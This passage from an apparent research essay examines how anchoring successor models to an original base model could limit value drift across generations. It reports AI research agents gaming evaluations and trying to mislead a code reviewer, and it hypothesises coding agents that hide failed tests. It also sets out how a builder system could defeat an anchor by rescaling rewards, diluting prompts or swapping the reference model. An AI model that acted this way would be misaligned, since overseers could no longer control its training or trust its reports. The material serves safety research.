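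The averaging formula suggests that a weight of 0.2 does little in one generation, lowering concealment only from 30% to 24%. It could do more if developers applied it in every generation. Suppose RL adds two percentage points to the rate of some unwanted behavior in each generation, and each generation writes all the pretraining text for the next. Without a teacher, the rate keeps rising by two points per generation. With the original base model as teacher at α = 0.2, each round of pretraining removes a fifth of the accumulated increase, which levels off at 8 points after pretraining and 10 after RL.

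This calculation assumes, unrealistically, that pretraining reaches its optimum and that RL adds the same amount each time. It also applies to useful changes, so a new skill that spread through the text in the same way would lose a fifth of its accumulated gain each round unless people or other sources supplied fresh examples.

### Copying a weak teacher or only its training

The drawbacks of direct imitation are clearer after pretraining. *Learning beyond Teacher* and several later papers try to make students better than their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this is hard when the teacher is the weaker model, because the two models' distributions differ too much for direct distillation to work well and the student loses general abilities it already had. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly warns that students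 inherit the limits of small teachers trained with RL.

It solves this by distilling only what RL changed in the teacher. If π_T is the teacher after RL and π_R is the same model before it, the student learns from ln π_T − ln π_R and ignores the teacher's absolute probabilities. A raw base model has no such change to pass on. But developers could instruction-tune the original base model on human-written answers, then transfer the effect of that training to every successor.

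In the earlier example of a dangerous request, instruction training raised the refusal rate from 5% to 95%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 361. If a successor refuses 20% of such requests, applying the same multiplier raises its rate to 98.9%, and the successor would not have to copy the old model's mistakes in chemistry. The weakness is that the multiplier stays the same however far the successor has drifted, whereas a fixed anchor would apply a stronger correction as the drift grew. If later generations drift until they refuse only one request in 10,000, multiplying the odds by 361 brings the rate back to just 3.5%.

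*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) restricts the teacher further. The student learns from an automatic check of its answers, and the teacher's change only strengthens updates that the check already supports. Students trained this way improved faster, and their responses stayed closer to those of models trained with RL alone than to those of their weak teachers. The method is good for capability but useless against a flawed reward, because it doesn't change where training ends up, which an anchor has to do.

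### A frozen teacher or a moving one

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed teacher with ones that are updated during training. A single model plays both teacher and student. As the teacher, it sees a question together with an expert's answer. As the student, it sees only the question, writes its own answer, and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when it saw the expert's answer, so the student could learn from the teacher.

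The team tried three versions of the teacher's weights. Training with the frozen base model as the teacher was stable, but the student was consistently worse because the teacher never incorporated what the student had learned. When the current student served as its own teacher, small random changes fed back into the next update and grew until training diverged. A moving average of the student's recent weights worked best, since it followed the student's progress while smoothing out the noise.

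These results match experience with reference resets in long RL runs, where a fixed reference eventually limited the model's improvement. They do not show that a moving average would make a good anchor. If each step replaces 1% of the average with the current student, the original model's share falls below 1% after 500 steps. Over many generations, the moving average would therefore behave like a chained reference with a short delay.

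The frozen teacher also had to do more here than an anchor would. It was the only source of the new skill, so its failure to improve directly limited the student. In the anchor proposal, a reward supplies new skills and the frozen model only has to limit changes in other behavior, so its stability matters more than whether it is up to date.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a short corrective stage, a method from Thinking Machines Lab. They fine-tuned a model on a new task, then used on-policy distillation from the base model on general prompts to restore abilities lost in fine-tuning. This recovered only some of them.

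### Repairing a model from an earlier checkpoint

The Indian company Gnani.AI made a more successful repair. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased version of the company's model, which has about 32 billion parameters and covers English and eight Indian languages. The company trained it with RL against a judge, a second model that compares answers and scores their helpfulness. The model gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of professional knowledge, but it lost behaviors that the judge did not reward. When a task called for a short phrase copied from a passage, the model put the phrase in a sentence, which lowered its score on a measure of word overlap by 24 to 38 points. In translations into English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

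The team then used the checkpoint from before the judge's training as a teacher. The damaged model wrote answers to about 30,000 prompts, and the teacher gave its 64 most likely next tokens at every position. The loss weighted forward and reverse KL equally, and the team used no reward at this stage.

Distillation recovered 81% of the performance lost across the six benchmarks where scores had fallen. The model kept all of its gain in professional knowledge and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but only a third of its gain on a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaging the weights of the two models, which takes much less compute, recovered 41% of the loss on the phrase-copying tasks, while distillation recovered 84%.

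The prompts contained mathematics and multiple-choice questions but no translation or phrase copying. The teacher's behaviors returned even on tasks that the repair did not include. This is encouraging for an anchor, because developers won't know in advance which behaviors will drift.

Because distillation was imprecise, it also changed behavior that needed no repair. Scores fell by 2.6 points on an English test of instruction following and by 4.8 points on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages. On some tasks, the model more often gave an empty answer or failed to stop.

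This is the closest published case to using distillation as a corrective stage after RL, but the teacher was the student's immediate parent, with the same architecture and vocabulary and nearly the same abilities. The student had lost conventions about format and language, which the parent could still demonstrate perfectly. Distilling from an original base model ten generations older would bring back that model's habits just as indiscriminately, including its errors.

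### Comparing models with different vocabularies

Distillation, like the usual KL penalty, normally requires both models to share a vocabulary. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* that a list of 50,000 token probabilities has no direct counterpart in a list of 32,000.

Even when the words match, the way a teacher model splits them into tokens can mislead its student. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of a Llama 3 model completing "111+11=12", where the missing final digit is 2. The model's vocabulary has 122 as a single token, so its training text never contained the token 12 followed by the token 2. It therefore gives almost no probability to the correct digit, although it may be able to compute the sum. A student that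 writes one character at a time would learn from this teacher to avoid the correct digit.

Researchers have three main ways around the problem:

- **Text chunks.** *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) divides a text with both vocabularies, finds stretches where the boundaries line up, and compares the probability each model gives to the whole stretch. Because the number of possible alternatives is infinite, it compares only the chance of that stretch with the chance of anything else. The student gets one number per stretch instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.
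- **Bytes.** Singh and colleagues convert the teacher's predictions into probabilities for single bytes, the units computers use to store text. They attach a temporary byte-level output to the student, train through it, and then remove it.
- **Recalculated probabilities.** Phan and colleagues work out what probabilities the teacher would give if it used the student's vocabulary. This is exact and fast when the student's vocabulary is an earlier, smaller stage of the teacher's. In other cases developers must choose between a slow exact method and a fast approximation.

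The easy case usually won't apply to an anchor, because successors tend to have larger vocabularies than old models. Singh and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that no method, including their own, gave consistent gains across benchmarks, so they describe the problem as still open.

Different vocabularies are a smaller obstacle for a KL penalty on whole answers. To estimate that penalty, developers need only the total probability each model assigns to a finished text, and they can approximate the old model's by retokenizing the text with its vocabulary. But they lose a reliable score for each token, which is the main attraction of on-policy distillation.

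### Long answers and tool calls

An old teacher may also lose its ability to judge partway through an answer. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that as a student's reasoning grows longer, the teacher's predictions become less confident and less able to distinguish good next steps from bad ones. *ADWIN* (2026) reports the same decline and adds that longer answers more often contain text the teacher would be unlikely to write, where its guidance can do harm. According to *Pass the Baton* (2026), distillation also helps less when the teacher and student reason in incompatible ways.

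Suppose that near the start of an answer, the original base model gives 99% probability to an honest report and 1% to a false one, an advantage of 4.6 nats for the honest report. After 20,000 tokens of unfamiliar reasoning, the same model might give 60% and 40%, and the advantage would shrink to 0.4 nats. The anchor would then be weakest at the end of a long task, when an agent reports what it has done.

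Tool calls probably bring on this loss of confidence sooner, because an old base model would already predict them poorly. The decline appeared in these studies even though their teachers were current models chosen to be useful, rather than old base models.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding the student for choosing tokens after which the teacher remains confident. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics and coding benchmarks by 2.57 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. With an old base model as the teacher, the same reward would push a successor to reason in ways that are predictable from human text. People might find such reasoning easier to check, but the reward would discourage any method that leaves the old model uncertain.

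### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on traits through text that has nothing to do with them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes developed the same obsession. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in smaller open models.

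Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between models that shared a starting point. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and this shift leaves slight traces in the numbers the teacher generates. A student that learns to predict those numbers learns the same shift. A different model represents cats with a different direction, so the traces have little effect on it.

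*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that a shared starting point helps but is not necessary. The experiments used small base models that differed in initial weights, order of training data, corpus, size or architecture. When students trained on numbers from a copy of their own base model, 97% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run did. When the teacher's and student's base models had different initial weights and data order, 19% of runs did, and the typical effect was far smaller.

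With on-policy distillation, the method an anchor would use, sharing a starting point gave models no consistent advantage in passing on a preference. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The smallest teacher, with 160 million parameters, passed it to every larger model in its family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little of it when they were the teachers. So a weak model can change the preferences of a student more than 17 times its size.

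This is the best evidence that an old teacher might pass on values through ordinary text, but it is limited. The researchers gave their teachers one strong, simple preference, while a base model contains a mixture of many people's values. Much of the transfer also came by an obvious route, the probabilities of animal names. When the team removed those names from the comparison of probabilities in one version of the experiment, the effect dropped sharply, even though the training text had never mentioned the animal.

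The same evidence counts against chains in which each generation learns from text its predecessor wrote, because filters that remove visibly bad examples will miss traits that pass through harmless ones. Transfer through plain text is strongest when the new model starts from the old one's weights, and developers often build models this way.

Tang and colleagues moved the statement of the teacher's preference from the end of each training document to the start. The teacher remained about equally biased but passed on much less of that bias. Testing an anchor's behavior is therefore not enough to predict what it will teach, which is another reason to prefer a base model with public training data.

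A penalty toward a clean reference can block some of this transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning generated by teacher models with a hidden preference for a particular animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming that animal by 3.32 percentage points, compared with 0.85 points under a KL penalty toward the student's starting model. The average gain in mathematics was nearly the same, at 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without, although the penalty reduced one model's gain by 7.3 points.

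The timing of the penalty mattered as much as its strength. A penalty that was strong in the first third of training and then faded worked better than a constant one, and a penalty applied only at the end worked worse. An anchor should therefore be in place when a successor first trains on its predecessor's output. In these experiments, though, the reference was the teacher's own base model without the instruction to love an animal, so the two differed in little except the unwanted trait. An original base model would differ from a late predecessor in almost everything, and the penalty would apply to all of those differences.

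## Could the anchor cover only value-relevant behavior, and who would enforce it?

An old base model is a poor guide to mathematics and engineering, so one compromise is to anchor successors only on prompts that reveal their values. Developers would apply the KL penalty to prompts such as requests for dangerous help or invitations to lie, and let successors diverge freely on everything else. Fine-tuning experiments on small models suggest that this can preserve behavior on these and similar prompts while the model learns something new, but the protection weakens on less similar ones. If AI systems run the training, someone must also stop them from changing the penalty.

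### Anchoring only some prompts

If V is the set of chosen prompts, the training objective becomes

E[r] − β · (average of KL(π‖π₀) over the prompts in V)

The reward r still covers every task. When the penalty did too, a β low enough for a successor to solve half of the problems that the original solved once in a million attempts also let it conceal 99.99% of failed tests. If V contains the coding prompts on which tests fail, developers can set an effective β of 1 on those prompts and apply no penalty to mathematics. This limits concealment to 2.7%.

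Outside V, however, the optimal policy is the same as it would be with no anchor. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares parameters across prompts, so any protection outside V depends on how training generalizes, which only experiments can show.

Exempting mathematics from the anchor would suit developers, many of whom have already dropped the penalty for it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, describes a test in which the penalty pulled one of Skywork's models back toward its reference until its scores on a competition benchmark stopped improving. Two other projects in the survey kept the penalty and still reported large gains. A selective anchor would also take less compute, because the reference model would process only the answers to prompts in V.

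### Seven ways to protect alignment during training

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways to teach a model something new without spoiling its behavior elsewhere. Each method could use a small set of alignment examples, less than a quarter the size of the training data:

- mixing the examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight;
- a KL penalty toward the starting model on the examples;
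- a penalty for changes in the model's internal activity on the examples;
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that points along the gradient of the alignment loss;
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers;
- Safe LoRA, which restricts updates using the difference between a base model's weights and those of its aligned version;
- O-LoRA, which tries to keep the updates for the two kinds of data from overlapping.

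One experiment aimed to teach Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice but behave well on other subjects, using about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment examples. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between these goals. Mixing in the examples slightly worsened general alignment, and giving them more weight improved it at the expense of the medical task.

The other experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users. It began to confirm false claims about capital cities and medicine, even though it could answer correctly when asked directly. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best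 combination of skill and honesty, though the KL penalty also looked promising. Results varied widely across six repetitions, so the ranking is uncertain.

One reader of the post was surprised that the penalty beat mixing by so much. If the reference model wrote the example answers, the penalty should act much like adding more examples. The penalty may have done better partly because an example shows only the token its writer chose, while a KL penalty compares the probabilities of every possible token. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this reason for its own penalty, which keeps a model close to a frozen aligned model on alignment data alone.

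Mixing worked better than the penalty in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, but they applied the penalty to the harmful training examples, not to separate alignment prompts. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also penalized divergence on the training responses and found that this did not measurably help retain domain knowledge.

In both experiments, Azarbal and colleagues used the starting model, already trained as a chat assistant, as the reference. This choice matters more for a selective anchor than for a general one because V would consist largely of prompts on which a raw base model behaves badly.

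### Protecting behavior with a few stored prompts

A selective anchor needs a set of prompts that developers can keep for many generations. In *Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small set works. They stored 64 prompts from each old task and none of the answers. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the current model and had it answer the stored prompts. They then trained the model on the new task while training it to match the frozen copy's probabilities on those answers.

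The main test taught four sets of facts in succession to a language model with 219 million parameters that fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Using the stored prompts lowered the final average loss from 2.927 to 1.114, and from 2.168 to 0.891 when the sets came in reverse order. Training on all four sets at once gave 0.805. In a two-task version, matching the frozen copy's full probabilities gave a loss of 0.237, compared with 0.291 for training on the same generated text as ordinary examples. This supports the explanation for why a KL penalty can work better than mixing.

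The results were less consistent when the team checked generated answers. They trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, then on summarization and creative writing, and then retested the models on the mathematics.

| Model | Correct after math training | Correct at the end, no distillation | Correct at the end, with distillation | Right answer format at the end, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
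| 0.6 billion | 26.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 0.4%, 88.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.2% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 0.3%, 89.4% |
| 4 billion (archived run) | 75.8% | 8.4% | 74.3% | 0.0%, 98.4% |

The largest model kept almost everything. The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept the format of its answers but got more of them wrong than without distillation. A successor might likewise keep writing reports that sound honest after it has stopped checking whether they are true.

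This method is a chained reference, because the frozen copy is always the latest model. Li and colleagues note that it cannot restore what that model has already lost. Developers could turn it into a fixed anchor by having the original reference model answer the stored prompts in every generation. The original model could not help with skills it never had, but it might still be able to answer short questions about values.

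*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a modified KL penalty to preserve a model's mathematical skill, rather than its values, while RL trained it to chat. The model improved at chat about as much as it did with no penalty and kept far more of its mathematical skill. Training can therefore keep one area fairly stable while another changes, at least when the two are as distinct as mathematics and chat.

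Li and colleagues also derive a limit on how much behavior can change on prompts that nobody stored. In simplified form,

average drift ≤ drift on the stored prompts + L · (average distance to the nearest stored prompt)

Drift here is total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and L is the fastest rate at which drift can change as prompts become less alike. Suppose drift on the stored prompts is 0.02, L is 0.5 and the average distance is 0.3. The limit is then 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.17, with most of it coming from the second term. Raising β shrinks the first term but does not directly shrink the second. If a model learns to behave well only on the stored prompts, L becomes large and the limit no longer constrains drift.

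### Who decides which prompts concern values?

Requests that a model should refuse are the easiest to list, but a model's values also affect many other responses. Elcock and colleagues trained models only on mathematics or code and still found changes in safety, factuality and controllability, which includes accepting correction and seeking power. After supervised fine-tuning, changes in individual measures ranged from −26 to +18 percentage points, and about as many measures improved as worsened. Under RL, 47 of 60 measures stayed within five points of the starting model. Training on mathematics can therefore change a model's values if the anchor doesn't cover it, and a set of refusal prompts alone would miss many of the changes.

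Some methods automatically select what to protect. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) scores tokens by their importance to safety and applies the KL penalty only to the highest-scoring ones. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalizes movement along one direction in a model's internal activity that represents safety, but does not directly penalize movement at right angles to it. Developers don't have to choose prompts by hand, but they must still define safety before they can compute the scores or find the direction. They would need separate definitions for other values, such as honesty toward a colleague or fairness in a negotiation.

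### Agents mix skill with values

Values and skills are hardest to separate in agents. Our coding model might report or hide a failed test during a coding task, so a developer who exempts coding from the anchor also exempts the hiding of failed tests.

Training agents on harmless tasks can change their values too. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on benign web-navigation and coding tasks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on web tasks by 20%, and across the experiments agents also became more likely to carry out harmful requests. If an agent's capability depends partly on its willingness to finish tasks, a penalty that preserves refusals will sometimes interfere with learning the skill.

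Ordinary safety questions also can't substitute for agentic tasks. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models trained on several sets of agent transcripts. The models' scores on standard tests of bias, toxicity, truthfulness and dangerous knowledge worsened by similar amounts, but the models misbehaved as agents at clearly different rates. Models trained on transcripts with the harmful actions removed were still misaligned.

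Developers could apply the penalty only to the tokens of an agent's final report and not to its code. But the original model would then have to score the report after thousands of tokens of work it can barely follow, and by that point its preference for honesty may have weakened. Developers could instead give it a short statement of the test results and measure the probability it assigns to the report. This would suit an old model better, but someone would have to guarantee that the statement was true.

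### What happens away from the chosen prompts

Azarbal and colleagues found that alignment examples mainly protect behavior on related subjects. When they trained on greatest common divisors, only alignment examples about that subject prevented false agreement on it.

To explore why, researchers ran a toy experiment in which they taught a Gemma model to name a color according to the position of a point and a trigger word, then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else, while adding five also improved accuracy in other categories. Accuracy recovered easily on random strings, the category furthest in meaning from positive emotions, but barely recovered on words for negative emotions. If real training works the same way, the hardest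 behavior to protect is the one most similar to what the model is learning, which for a coding agent would be honesty about code.

A safeguard can also appear to work while misalignment survives in untested situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three remedies: diluting bad data with good, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, which adds training instructions that account for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to adopt it by default. All three could make a model look well behaved on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when prompts contained certain cues, which the experimenters found hard to predict. None of these remedies is a KL penalty, so the result is only indirect evidence about one. Still, a penalty on a fixed list of prompts leaves room for misalignment on other prompts, much as an RL agent can exploit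 an imitator in situations the imitator has never seen.

### Measuring divergence without penalizing it

Developers could instead leave training unchanged and use divergence from the original model as an alarm. After each generation, or at intervals during training, they would have the new model answer a fixed set of prompts, compute its divergence from the original, and stop or call for a review if the divergence passed a threshold.

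In the chained version of our coding example, an alarm that goes off when a model diverges from the original by 0.3 nats would stop the chain at the third generation, when the model conceals 17% of failures. An alarm with the same threshold for divergence from the previous generation would never go off.

An alarm reduces no capability until it goes off, and a reviewer can approve a beneficial change that a penalty would resist. The prompts still have to concern values, because better prediction of ordinary text would set off any reasonable alarm. Disastrous acts that remain rare would not set it off. And if developers respond to every alarm by retraining until it stops, they gradually turn the measure into a target by selecting for models that pass.

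The monitor built by Sahoo and colleagues, whose model repeatedly revised its own answers, is an early version of this idea. Its Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one in four ways:

| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Numerical representations of the two answers' meaning | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent answers against the original spread | 0.29 |
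| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists, code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word appears | 0.12 |

The team set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using human judgments of drift from a small calibration run. Average drift stayed below the threshold in every subject, at 0.32 in coding, 0.33 in mathematics and 0.35 in truthfulness.

The index does not measure values, though. If a model changes "one test failed" to "all tests passed" in an otherwise identical report, the words, layout and general topic stay almost the same, so the index should barely change. Rewriting a correct answer as a list could raise it more. This appears to be a problem in practice. On the truthfulness tasks, separate checks found 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, although average drift was well under the threshold.

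Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without the monitor, so the experiment cannot show that monitoring kept drift low. They also used the drift analysis to write the prompts for the next revision, so it served partly to correct drift and not only to detect it. They acknowledge that if the starting point were misaligned, the index would measure drift from the wrong baseline, and that a system built to evade the monitor might succeed.

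### When AI systems build the pipeline

An alarm or a penalty works only if the system building the successor cannot switch it off. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how such systems behave. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared their scores.

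For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents never saw. The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

The agents often used anchors themselves. Of their 1,601 methods, 63% included either a KL penalty toward the starting model or a sample of ordinary instruction data. These were meant to protect the model's capabilities while the agents changed its values, which is the reverse of the anchor proposal's purpose.

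One agent working on sycophancy added a recipe to the shared survey that uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher. The teacher sees a plain question, while the student sees the same question with pressure from the user and writes its own answer. Training minimizes the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities, so the student learns to answer as if the user had applied no pressure. Some pairs contain the plain question on both sides, to keep other behavior from changing. This was not the winning method, and the teacher was an instruction-tuned model, not a raw base model.

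A separate test on sycophancy supports the general approach. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Allowing distillation from a frozen copy raised this to 18.7%, and allowing any method raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Every method also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for any of its scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for the method reported for each of the ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet all of these methods passed. A divergence alarm based on small samples could also miss real changes.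 If the original conceals 1% of failures and a successor conceals 2.7%, we would expect two cases in 200 answers from the original and about five from the successor. But the original would produce five or more by chance about one time in 20.

Chen and colleagues then searched the agents' records for cheating and excluded 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a test's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. Some attempts fell into more than one group. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

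### Keeping the settings out of the builder's reach

Nobody has tested whether an automated researcher would tamper with a long-run anchor, but even a small risk per attempt matters when one project makes 1,601 attempts. A builder could defeat the penalty without changing the original weights. The closed-form solution depends on r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In our example, this would raise concealment from 2.7% to 99.6% while the recorded value of β stayed at 1. If the penalty is an average over prompts, adding nine harmless prompts for each important one also weakens it tenfold. The builder could also replace the reference with a recent model, so that each generation would be anchored to a recent predecessor instead of the original model.

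Chen and colleagues used controls that would also work well for an anchor. They kept the hidden test data under a separate user account so that the agents could not read it. An agent could submit a model and receive total scores, but it could not run the evaluator itself. Each approval applied to one exact version of the code, and any edit required a new review. For an anchor, the protected settings would have to include the reference weights, β, the reward scale, the prompts and the code that computes the divergence. A separate service could supply the reference model's token probabilities during training without letting the builder alter them.

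Some prompts should stay secret as well. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve performance on a single test of resistance to malicious instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on one related test and closed only 2.0% on another. A builder that knows every prompt in V could satisfy the anchor in the same narrow way, even without intending to cheat. Developers therefore need one set of prompts for the penalty and another, kept out of training, for checking the result. An outside group with the finished model, the original reference and the secret prompts could measure the divergence itself, without relying on the builder's account of training.

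These controls do not cover the training data. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 but could not change the training method. With about 2,400 examples, it brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72%. This is encouraging for automated alignment work, but it also means that a builder with no control over β or the reference can still change a successor's values a great deal. Reviewers would have to inspect the data too, and they may miss hidden traits, which can pass through examples that look harmless.

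In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and approved the code, so researcher and reviewer probably shared some blind spots. If each new generation also supplies the reviewer for the next, the reviewer can drift along with the models it approves, even while the reference stays frozen. Developers could keep an older reviewer, but it would understand less and less of the code. People would then have to approve any change to the anchor, and they would need enough independence to refuse when the penalty is slowing down a commercially important model.
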